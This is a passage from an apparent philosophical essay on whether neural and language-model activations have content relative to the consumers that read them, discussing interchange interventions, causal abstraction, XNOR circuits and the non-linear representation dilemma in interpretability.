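The fourth step is the weak one. Edinburgh is north of London and south of Inverness, whether or not anyone compares it with either city. Content could likewise be a relation between a state, what it represents, and the consumer that reads it. The pattern (3, 1) would represent a total of 4 for the unit that adds and a surplus of 2 for the unit that subtracts. Researchers choose which of these facts to report according to their interests, but those interests don't make either fact true.

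The marriage example supports this reply better than it supports the argument. A marriage under one country's law remains a legal fact while the other country exists next door. Only the merger causes trouble, because it replaces two sets of laws with one. Nothing similar happens when we give the dots network a second output unit, since the first goes on adding as before. Hacohen and Vishne seem to reason that because a fact about one consumer doesn't involve the other, it holds only while somebody ignores the other.

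They conclude that neural representations lack "original" content, which they define as content that is both intrinsic to the vehicle and independent of outside interests. Content relative to a consumer isn't intrinsic to the vehicle, but it can still be independent of outside interests. Millikan's theory never made content intrinsic either, since what a dance represents depends on what its followers have done in the past. So the argument shows that such a state has no content apart from a consumer, but not that its content is subjective.

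Theories of animal signals already use a relation of this kind. The chapter *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. On its account, a call is true when the monkeys' response would help them survive, so the first call represents a leopard. If leopards also responded to this call by giving up the hunt, their response would be appropriate only when the monkeys had noticed them. A monkey that called at a shadow while an unnoticed leopard hid nearby would then produce a call that was true for the other monkeys and false for the leopard.

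The leopard is a problem for Millikan's theory, which requires a signal's producer and consumer to cooperate. In *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2009) argues that many animal signals lack this cooperation, and proposes that consumers alone determine whether a trait is a signal and what it means. One trait can then mean different things to different consumers. Stegmann's proposal drops the producer's role, which other philosophers use to keep content from becoming too specific, but a theory could keep that role and still make content relative to the consumer.

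Pohl and colleagues describe neural representation in terms of the relations among a neural response, the features it may represent and its downstream effects. If a response has several downstream effects, this description does not require treating one of them as privileged.

### Two projections as two vehicles

Another reply is that the two contents belong to different vehicles. A vending machine may test a coin's weight and its diameter. It is more precise to say that the weight carries one piece of information and the diameter another than to say that the coin carries both. Similarly, the sum of the two firing rates could be one vehicle and their difference another. Each would have a single content, so the second step of the argument would fail.

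Hacohen and Vishne hold that the vehicle is the population as a whole, because no single neuron tracks X or Y. That doesn't follow, because the sum and the difference of the two neurons' activations are distinct quantities, even though each depends on both neurons. An interchange intervention can change either quantity without changing the other.

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston doubts that the brain can be divided into separate vehicles, parts that are distinct in space and time, carry different contents, and pass them along like the steps of an algorithm. Burnston argues that methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, do not support this division, because each part contributes to the state of the whole. This is a good objection to vehicles that each occupy their own patch of tissue,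 but directions in activation space can share the same tissue.

Such directions may also matter to the brain itself, not only to the people who analyse it. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes the hypothesis that brain areas communicate through a small subspace of their activity, meaning a limited set of directions. In its model of the visual system, the activity that predicts activity in the next area has fewer dimensions than the activity that predicts activity elsewhere in the same area. If the brain works this way, two consumers of one population could respond to different projections of its activity.

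This reply fails when two consumers depend on the same number. For example, suppose a single unit's value is meant to equal the number of dots in a picture. Consumer A doubles the value, and consumer B checks only whether it is greater than 5. For a picture with six dots, A produces 12 and B produces "yes". If a fault raises the unit's value to 9, A wrongly produces 18, but B still correctly produces "yes". The same state is then wrong for A and right for B, and a single number has no second direction that could serve as a second vehicle.

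Treating the vehicles as two properties of the unit, having the value 6 and having a value above 5, makes them relative to consumers, because nobody would pick out the second property without first looking at B. This reply therefore becomes the claim that content is a relation among three things. The two properties also cannot vary independently, because any intervention that changes whether the value is above 5 must change the value.

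Markram, Wang and Tsodyks (1998), in *Differential signaling via the same axon of neocortical pyramidal neurons*, found something similar in the cortex when they recorded from three or four connected neurons at a time. When a pyramidal neuron fired rapidly, its connection to another pyramidal neuron weakened with use, while its connection to an inhibitory neuron strengthened. The same train of spikes therefore had different effects on the two targets. According to their mathematical analysis, each target receives a mixture of the firing rate, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and the mixture depends on the connection. The targets respond to overlapping mixtures of the rate and its rate of change, even if we call these two separate vehicles.

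### A model that finds and names the largest number

Hindupur and colleagues trained a small model in which two consumers of one pattern can be examined in detail. The model reads sequences of 100 numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, and at every position reports the largest number so far. It has an embedding for each number, a vector of 128 entries that training adjusts.

The model processes a sequence in two stages. The first is attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different positions. The model scores each number so far, including the current one, by multiplying that number's embedding entry by entry with the current number's embedding and adding up the products. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting greater weights, and uses them to average the embeddings. If nearly all the weight is on the largest number,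 this average is nearly that number's embedding. The second stage is an output layer with one vector for each of the thousand possible answers. The model scores each vector against the average in the same way and gives the answer with the highest score.

Language models normally transform each embedding in several ways before attention uses it. Hindupur and colleagues left these transformations out, so that both stages had to work with the same vectors. The model was still right more than 99.9% of the time in each of four training runs.

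Attention needs to know which number is larger, and the output layer needs to know which number it is. To see how one embedding can serve both, choose a direction p of length 1 and split the embedding of each number i into two parts:

Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

Here aᵢ is the distance the embedding extends along p, and rᵢ is the remainder, which is perpendicular to p. Let q be the current number, m the largest number so far and k a smaller competitor. The score that q gives to m is the product of their embeddings:

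E_q · E_m = a_q a_m (p · p) + a_q (p · r_m) + a_m (r_q · p) + r_q · r_m

Since p has length 1, p · p is 1. The two middle terms are 0 because the remainders are perpendicular to p. That leaves a_q a_m + r_q · r_m. The score for k has the same form, and subtracting it gives the margin by which m wins:

E_q · E_m − E_q · E_k = a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q · (r_m − r_k)

The first term depends only on positions along p, and the second only on the remainders. For example, if a_q = 2, a_m = 5, a_k = 3, r_q · r_m = 0.5 and r_q · r_k = 1.5, then the first term is 4 and the second is −1, so m scores 3 higher than k. Whenever the first term is positive and larger than the absolute value of the second, positions along p determine which one scores higher.

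Hindupur and colleagues took p to be the direction along which the embeddings vary most. It accounted for about 70% of their variance, and positions along it rose almost perfectly with the numbers. The first term was large enough to decide the comparison in about 99% of all combinations of q, m and k. When m and k were neighbours, such as 400 and 401, it did so in only 45% of combinations, mostly because neighbours were often in the wrong order along p.

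The output layer could not have identified the correct answers from p alone. If every embedding were just aᵢp, its product with the vector U_j for answer j would be aᵢ(p · U_j). A larger aᵢ would scale the products for all the answers by the same factor, so the same answer would score highest whatever the number was. In the trained model, the remainder alone nearly always scored the correct answer far enough above the others to outweigh any contribution from p.

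### Swapping order and identity

Hindupur and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether the two stages depend on different parts of the embedding. They took the second number in a sequence and replaced part of its embedding with the same part of a larger number's embedding. The order patch replaced only the part along p, and the readout patch replaced the rest.

Consider the sequence 1, 300, 150, 350, 420, with 400 as the source of the replacement. If attention depends only on p and the output layer only on the remainder, the model should give these answers:

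| Change to the second number | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 300 | 300 | 350 | 420 |
| Whole embedding of 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 420 |
| Order patch | 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 420 |
| Readout patch | 1 | 400 | 400 | 350 | 420 |

With the order patch, the second number should be treated as 400 in comparisons but still read out as 300. With the readout patch, it should read out as 400 until it is compared with 350, which should rank higher because the comparison still treats the second number as 300.

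The team measured how often each patch transferred order at positions like the fourth, where a later number has exceeded the original value but not the source. They measured how often it transferred identity at positions where the original value is still the largest. The order patch transferred order at 40% of the relevant positions and identity at under 1%. The readout patch transferred identity at 92% and order at under 3%. Replacing the whole embedding transferred both almost perfectly.

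The 40% is low, but most failures occurred when the source was only slightly larger than the competing number. In these cases, the patched number usually still got the highest score, but attention spread its weight over several numbers, and the model didn't output the patched one. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that attention was mainly using something else. In a second test, the team replaced a new maximum with a decoy 10 below the previous maximum, then gave the decoy the new maximum's position along p. The model answered with the decoy in 87% of cases, even though it had already received a larger number.

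Patches along other directions transferred neither order nor identity. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the embeddings differ less along those directions, so the patches were much smaller. The average change was 12.5 along p, 2.2 along the direction with the second-most variation, and 1.1 along random directions.

The team's probe would have given a misleading picture of attention. It recovered the numbers almost perfectly, but its direction was about 77 degrees from p. The probe is another consumer, supplied by the researchers, and it could use anything in the embedding that helped to recover the number. A cruder method, subtracting the average embedding of the smaller 500 numbers from that of the larger 500, gave a direction only about 9 degrees from p.

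Attention and the output layer don't divide the embedding perfectly. The team also tested the model on all 499,500 pairs of different numbers, in both orders. The model was right 99.97% of the time when the larger number came second, but 98.8% when the larger number came first. If the larger number came first and the two were neighbours, such as 401 followed by 400, the model was right only 56% of the time. This happens because a number's remainder has a large product with itself, which pulls attention towards the current number. That pull helps when the current number is larger and hurts when it is smaller. The remainder therefore influences attention without indicating which number is larger. If use meant any causal influence, we would have to say that attention uses the remainder to compare numbers.

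The order direction also depended on how attention worked. When Hindupur and colleagues replaced the products with scores based on the distance between embeddings, the model reached 96.3% accuracy by some other method. The direction with the most variation accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and positions along it no longer rose with the numbers. The embeddings kept both parts when the researchers instead changed the output layer to one that could have identified numbers along a single line.

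### Variable or property, and for which consumer

Whether the embedding of 300 encodes a property or the value of a variable seems to depend on the consumer. Attention uses it as a quantity, since attention depends on how far it extends along p compared with the embeddings of other numbers. The output layer uses it more like one of a thousand labels, each with its own vector to match. In this model we can still classify each part of the embedding separately, with the part along p encoding a variable and the remainder encoding something closer to a set of properties.

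We cannot always assign each kind of consumer its own part of the pattern. Suppose the half-circle of numbers feeds both the hundred detectors and the comparing unit. Most of the detectors use the first coordinate, and so does the comparing unit, so their parts overlap. The unit that A doubles and B checks against a threshold has no parts to assign.

*Representation in LLMs*, by Mallory, distinguishes the number of dimensions along which a medium can vary from the number to which the operations that use it are sensitive. The half-circle's medium has two dimensions. The comparing unit is sensitive to one of them, and the detectors together are sensitive to both. The number of dimensions in the medium depends only on the activations, but the number to which a consumer is sensitive can differ between consumers.

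We could restore a single answer by saying that a pattern encodes a variable if any consumer treats it as one, but then one comparing unit among a thousand detectors would turn a set of labels into a quantity. We could instead give priority to the consumer that matters most to the output. In the running-maximum model, however, attention has to select the right number and the output layer has to produce it. The model would fail if either stage were missing, so it is hard to see what could give one of them priority.

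If content is relative to a consumer, the question "does this pattern encode a variable or a property?" may have no single answer. Two researchers could study the same activations, give opposite answers and both be right, because one had looked at the comparing unit and the other at the detectors. A claim such as "this network represents numbers as a quantity" would be incomplete until someone specified which later process it applied to. Training a new output layer on an existing network could also give its activations additional content without changing the activations.

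Some philosophers would regard it as a fault in the theory that one activation pattern can have several contents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that a theory of content suffers from indeterminacy if it allows several contents where science and common sense support only one. By that test, several contents are no problem in the running-maximum model or in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, because the experiments point to more than one. The test would count against the theory if an extra consumer produced a second content where everyone expects only one. There seems to be little reason to expect in advance that the narrower question about variables and properties has a single answer.

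The same question arises for large language models. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but the comparison relied largely on a single direction for each number. When the team ran the model on 3 and 10 and inserted activations from a run on 60 and 10, the model answered 3. The inserted activations had changed which position the model chose, but not which number it read from that position. The team says that other tasks, such as addition, may use more of the curve, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the number helix suggests that addition does so in other language models. If one model compares numbers mostly along single directions but uses more of the curve to add them, its comparisons and additions are different consumers of the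 same activations.

Even the comparison in Qwen has more than one consumer. After an attention head combines information about the two numbers, some units in the next layer respond only to numbers in a limited range, or compare the two numbers only within such a range. Units in the following layer combine these partial results into a comparison that works across the whole range. Some of the early units individually act much like category detectors, but together with the later units they compare quantities. The answer to "variable or property?" can therefore depend on how much of the network counts as a single consumer.

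## Choosing the level at which use is described

An account of how a network uses its activations depends on the level of description, as the comparison in Qwen shows. Choosing a level requires two separate decisions, whose task counts (the next layer's, a larger subsystem's, the whole agent's or an outside observer's) and how finely to describe the computation that performs it. Two researchers may agree that a network has to output which of two numbers is larger, and still disagree about whether it compares two quantities or looks up each pair in a table.

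### Users at different scales

A frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its midbrain, responds to moving dark spots, and this response leads the frog to snap at them. Baker and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have known this for decades but still disagree about what the response represents. The usual candidates are a fly, food, and a small dark moving thing.

The frog's response could represent a small dark moving thing, food, or a fly, and each candidate suits a different user. The motor circuits that aim the tongue do their job if there is a small moving target in the right place. The frog as a whole needs something nutritious. A biologist surveying the pond may care only about how many flies the frog eats. The candidates also differ in which responses count as errors. A response to a passing piece of dark cardboard is correct if it represents a small dark moving thing, but wrong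 if it represents food or a fly. A response to a dangled pellet of meat is wrong only if it represents a fly.

Some studies reportedly found that frogs attack cardboard cutouts of worms just as they attack real worms, although the cutouts share only the worms' general shape and movement. Baker and colleagues say it is natural to infer that prey detection relies only on features that worms and cutouts share. This is good evidence about what triggers the attack, but someone who thinks the frog's neural state represents food can reply that the cutouts fooled the frog.

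Making content relative to a consumer worked well in the running-maximum model, where attention and the output layer use the same embeddings for different purposes. The frog's motor circuits, however, are part of the frog, and the frog uses the tectum's response through them. We can still say that the response represents a small dark moving thing for the motor circuits and food for the frog, but the only difference is then what counts as success for each. An experimenter who changes the response and watches the tongue will see the same result whichever one we treat as the user.

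We can also describe the whole agent's task in more than one way. The texture of the maze's walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but Baker and colleagues note that it may matter if the task is to find food, because the rat may be able to climb out over a rough wall and look elsewhere. Getting through the maze may be a special case of finding food, which may be a special case of staying alive.

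Suppose a state carrying information about texture makes the rat pause at rough walls. Someone who studies navigation will probably treat the pauses as noise, while someone who studies foraging may think the rat is checking whether it can climb. The state has the same effect in both studies, but only the second gives a reason to say the rat uses the information. A criterion that requires a contribution to a task, as Harding's does, can therefore give different results for the same rat unless the task is specified.

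A researcher who probes the dots network for the surplus of red doesn't thereby make the network use it, but the decoder in a brain-computer interface is harder to exclude as a user. Engineers look for brain activity from which they can decode an intended movement, then use the decoder to control a device such as a robotic arm. Baker and colleagues point out that this can work whether or not the brain already uses the activity. Once a person relies on the arm to eat and drink, the decoder looks like a genuine consumer of that activity. It differs from a laboratory probe mainly in that its output affects how well the person gets on, so choosing a user can also mean deciding what counts as part of the agent.

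### Whether researchers' interests select the content

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that researchers choose contents to suit their purposes. Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* to answer it. For Egan, a theory in computational neuroscience consists of the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the facts about which features of the environment normally accompany which internal states. She thinks these are enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Content is only a "gloss" that connects the theory to what originally interested people. For example, cells that respond to faces also respond to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. Because researchers and their readers want to know about face recognition, researchers say that the cells represent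 faces.

Egan sets two conditions for content to be more than a gloss. Scientists must distinguish internal states partly by their content, so that a change of content would mean a change in the system itself. And a natural relation, not convenience, must determine the content.

Heemskerk argues that a study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that a face cell in effect multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Both kinds compute a weighted sum, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by their content, not by the function they compute.

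This isn't convincing by itself, since weighted sums with different weights are different functions. In the dots network, for example, the total and the surplus are both weighted sums of the same two units. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines a cell's weights, which reflect how it responds to shape or appearance. But Egan's theory already includes facts about what accompanies what, and these seem to be enough to identify which weights concern shape.

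A better part of the defence limits what a neuron can represent to differences that the rest of the brain can detect. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue. The neurons downstream treat any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher could tell the colours apart by recording from the neuron, but the rest of the brain could not, so the neuron can't represent anything that depends on the difference. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's interests. In the study of face cells, though, where the limit falls is still a hypothesis. Chang and Tsao showed that they could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, and concluded that the brain probably decodes faces in a similar way.

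Heemskerk applies the same idea to toads, whose prey detection raises the same problem as the frog's. The presence of flies may make a toad more likely to feed, but perhaps the toad can decode only the presence of little black dots. This favours the dots as the content, but it does so by treating a small part of the toad as the user. The circuits that aim the tongue can't decode whether something is nutritious, so a theory based only on what they can decode will never identify food as the content. To explain why toads snap at dots in the first place, we have to consider what the whole animal gains from it.

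Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, also ties representation to researchers' purposes, but leaves more to evidence. On this account, describing cells as representing faces means using a relationship in the environment as a model of the brain, namely the relationship between an object's visible features and whether it is a face. Cases that don't fit the model, such as a convincing fake face, count as misrepresentations if researchers have no interest in modelling them. Richmond compares this with the frog's cardboard worms.

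Researchers still need grounds for preferring one description of the task to another, such as how well it fits an animal's other behaviour and how much it leaves out. For example, activity in a rodent's hippocampus correlates with both the animal's location and the direction it is about to turn. The second correlation exists only because the animals tend to move to one side before they turn. Richmond considers this enough to justify describing the activity as representing location.

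Egan therefore seems right that interests determine which task researchers set out to explain, but it doesn't follow that interests determine what the system uses to accomplish it. In the frog's case, "small dark moving thing" describes what triggers the snap, and "food" explains why frogs snap at all. Both descriptions can be true whatever researchers' interests are. "Fly" is harder to justify if the frog would also snap at a beetle of the same size and benefit equally from eating it.

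### Two circuits for one task

Even if everyone agrees on the task, there may be several ways to describe how a network performs it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose an account of when such a description is correct. Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and other animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two squares and two smiling faces, and also for a square with a circle and a smile with a frown. It is no for two squares and a smile with a frown.

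An obvious method is to check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and then check whether the two results agree. We can write this as a circuit of XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. With the four objects as inputs A₁ to A₄, each of them 0 or 1, the circuit is:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

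A second circuit gives the same answers in a different way:

D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄))

C = D₂

Here D₂ computes the whole answer from the four inputs, and the output copies D₂. D₁ still indicates whether the first pair matches, but nothing downstream uses it. Like the surplus of red dots, it can be decoded perfectly but does not affect the output.

The invertible map B₁ = D₁, B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂) converts the variables of the second circuit into those of the first. Its inverse is D₁ = B₁, D₂ = XNOR(B₁, B₂). For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, the table shows what happens in the second circuit when we change D₁ alone, and when we make the change that corresponds to changing B₁ alone.

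| Change | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set D₁ to 0, keep D₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B₁ to 0, keep B₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D₁ and B₁ always have the same value, but changing B₁ affects the output and changing D₁ does not, because we hold a different variable fixed in each case. If we change D₁ and keep D₂ fixed, B₁ and B₂ both change, and their effects on the output cancel out. To change B₁ and keep B₂ fixed, we also have to change D₂, which the output copies.

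Geiger and colleagues give a different method for setting B₁ to 0. They fix D₁ at 1 and make D₂ depend only on whether A₃ and A₄ match, which, by the arithmetic above, sets B₁ to 1. Setting B₁ to 0 requires fixing D₁ at 0 and making D₂ equal to 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. This error doesn't affect their argument.

The same thing can happen in the dots network. The pattern (3, 1) has three red dots and one blue dot. If we lower the red count to 2 and keep the blue count at 1, the output falls from 4 to 3. But we could also describe the pattern by its red count and its total. If we lower the red count to 2 and keep the total at 4, the pattern becomes (2, 2), and the output stays at 4. Whether the number of red dots affects the output depends on which other variable we hold fixed.

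Someone who applies the use criterion to the second circuit must therefore decide whether D₁ is idle or the circuit uses it as B₁. Most people would probably say that D₁ is idle, since the circuit would work as before without it. But in trained networks, a variable is often spread over many units, and researchers routinely recode the activations to find it. So the use criterion needs a rule about which recodings count.

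### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues build their account on the theory of causal abstraction, in which both a network and an algorithm are causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a function that computes it from other variables. Intervening on the model means overriding one of these functions, for example by fixing a variable at 0. The network implements the algorithm if we can match them in the following way.

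1. Convert the network's activations to new coordinates with an invertible map, the alignment map. This changes the description of the network but loses no information.
2. Assign each variable of the algorithm its own set of coordinates, together with a rule that turns their values into a value of the variable. Some coordinates may be left over.
3. Make corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm. Their results must always agree.

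The third step amounts to an equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same result as when we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it.

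The rule in the second step allows the algorithm to ignore detail. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues designed by hand, the first hidden unit outputs A₁ − A₂ and the second outputs A₂ − A₁, with negative values replaced by 0. The two outputs are equal only if A₁ = A₂, so the rule for B₁ checks whether they are equal. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give B₁ the value 0, so the description does not distinguish them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this assignment matters because even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

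Trained networks rarely match an algorithm unit by unit. Geiger and others found earlier that a network trained on the matching task did not fit the first circuit this way, but did fit it after a rotation of the activation space. Researchers use distributed alignment search to find such rotations. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method as making interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates and training the rotation, with the network itself fixed, so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match.

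Geiger and colleagues suggest that when part of a network is matched to a variable in an algorithm, it inherits its content from that variable. If B₂ in the algorithm means that two faces have the same expression, then whatever corresponds to B₂ in a network or a child's brain means that too. This makes content depend on how finely we describe the computation. Suppose a network treats one pair of faces with different expressions as if they matched, and so gives a wrong answer. If we say the network implements the original algorithm with one flaw, it has misrepresented the faces. But a more detailed algorithm, in which B₂ has an exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and under that description there is no misrepresentation. As Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, we can speak of error only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one.

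The level of detail in the description also affects whether a pattern encodes a property or a variable. In a causal model, a function only pairs inputs with outputs, so a table listing the larger number in each pair and the rule "say which is larger" are the same algorithm, and no experiment could tell them apart. They differ only when we add intermediate steps, such as a separate detector for each number in one algorithm and a subtraction in the other. Someone who says that a network uses its numbers as quantities is therefore making a claim about these steps and has to find them in the network.

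### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves from five assumptions that if we can use any alignment map, we can find whatever intermediate steps we look for.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activation patterns in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
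3. In every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation pattern that would lead to it.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. One can assign a unit to each of its variables in the right order and still have at least one unit left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which the network matches it in every interchange intervention. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic. For example, they prove that the second assumption almost always holds for language models with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

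The proof builds the map layer by layer. The main idea is to define a map that identifies the input from its activation pattern, computes the algorithm's variables for that input and puts each in a separate coordinate. This is possible because every input has its own pattern. The other coordinates keep the rest of the information. An interchange intervention then combines a variable from one input with the other coordinates from a second input. When no input produces that combination, one can choose to convert it back to an activation pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the final pattern into an output.

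Philosophers will recognise this problem from Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued decades ago that implementing a computation is trivial if all it requires is that we can map a system's states onto the computation's. Many philosophers expected the problem to go away if causes and effects also had to match, including in hypothetical cases. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to a definition that already requires this.

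The result is a serious problem for a use criterion that depends only on causal role. Suppose "the network uses this state as a quantity" means that the network matches, under some alignment map, an algorithm that uses a quantity. For a network that satisfies the result's assumptions, this claim is true, but so is the claim that the network looks up labels in a table. The criterion therefore can't decide between the two descriptions, as it was supposed to.

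### Random networks that pass the test

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared maps that left the units unchanged, linear maps that preserved lengths and angles, and non-linear maps made of small invertible neural networks.

They first used the matching task, with lists of four numbers in place of shapes and faces. Their networks solved it more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the match with the two-step algorithm was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would normally suggest that the third layer no longer keeps the two comparisons separate. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The team then tried untrained networks with random weights, and the most complex maps still reached more than 80%, where guessing would give about 50% if the task's two answers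 were equally common.

One algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step, scored near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, since the activations do seem to contain the first list. So a map that the theorem guarantees can be hard to find in practice.

The second task was indirect object identification. For example, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then the words "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The team tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they could align the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align it with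 the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task, but less accurately than with the random ones.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random model that can't identify who received the mango doesn't compute the order of the names for that purpose, so the map must have supplied that computation.

In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A high score with this map therefore could not show whether the model had learned the task. A linear map's score was informative because it could have been low. It rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

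### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that three common tools for finding features, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search with rotations, all produce linear features. The Pythia results seem to support this choice, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't back that impression with an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

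The assumption that representations are linear is also false of some networks. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence can store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, so several symbols can share a line. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who look only with linear maps are unlikely to find one. With linear maps, researchers may miss what a network does, while with unrestricted maps they can find anything, and there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

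The best reason for using linear maps is that the next layer usually starts by computing weighted sums, so the choice of map depends on which part of the network counts as the user. Excluding variables that a weighted sum cannot extract is reasonable if the user is the next layer, but not if the user is the whole rest of the network, because several layers together can extract much more.

Allowing only linear recodings also leaves some choices open. Describing the dots by red count and total, instead of by red and blue, is a linear recoding, and it changes whether the red count affects the output. Allowing only rotations would exclude this recoding, because the directions for red and total are not perpendicular. But whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the scale of the units. If an engineer doubled the second unit's value and halved its weight in the sum, the network would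 give the same outputs, yet the directions for the total and the surplus would no longer be perpendicular. It would be odd if that rescaling changed what the network represents.

Another proposal is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. This would count against the map in the proof, which has to compute the whole algorithm. The map between the two circuits is harder to judge. It needs only one XNOR gate, but the first circuit has only three gates, so it isn't obvious whether the map counts as simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes finding a general measure of computational simplicity for the parts of a network as an open problem. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure of how long an explanation is, but divides it into an objective component for the structure and a subjective component for aligning the parts with whoever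 interprets them. If that is the best we can do, Egan could say that the penalty reintroduces interests.

Some researchers avoid learned maps altogether. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) responds to Sutter and colleagues by fixing the map in advance. Its method simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms, then compares the remaining activations with the original ones without transforming either. A fixed map can't learn the task, so a good score has to come from the network. But the method can describe the network only in terms of its existing activations, so it will miss a variable that appears only after a rotation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is less strict. It allows that several alignment maps may fit the same network and algorithm, but uses linear maps with a limit on how much they can stretch the activations.

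The presentation *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests taking candidate algorithms from linguistic theory, such as known rules for how sounds change within words. That would give researchers better hypotheses, but an unrestricted map would still fit a good hypothesis and a bad one equally well.

### Requiring predictions

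Sutter and colleagues also found that a non-linear map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, which is roughly what one would expect if the map, rather than the model, was performing the computation. One could therefore require a map to work on new kinds of input before concluding anything from it.

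Geiger and colleagues hold a similar view but use a different criterion. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm for its task, since each map shows how to control the network as the algorithm dictates. But they deny that every implementation explains much. Suppose a child has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really checks each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map made to fit the old examples gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal role alone is not enough for representation either, at least when we want to predict what a system will do in new situations.

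There is some evidence that the right variables help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when language models would answer correctly. One method checked whether the model's activations contained the key variables of an algorithm, and another used the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both did better than methods that ignored causal role. In one task, a model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and the unfamiliar inputs gave the price in another currency. The result shows that some alignments are more than a summary of the data used to find them, but because the maps were linear, it doesn't show that prediction could replace a restriction on maps.

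*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. For alignment maps, an untrained network is a natural control. If the same kind of map scores as well on a random model as on a trained one, the score is not evidence that the trained model uses the proposed variable. This test doesn't require a general theory of simplicity, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both score higher on the trained model.

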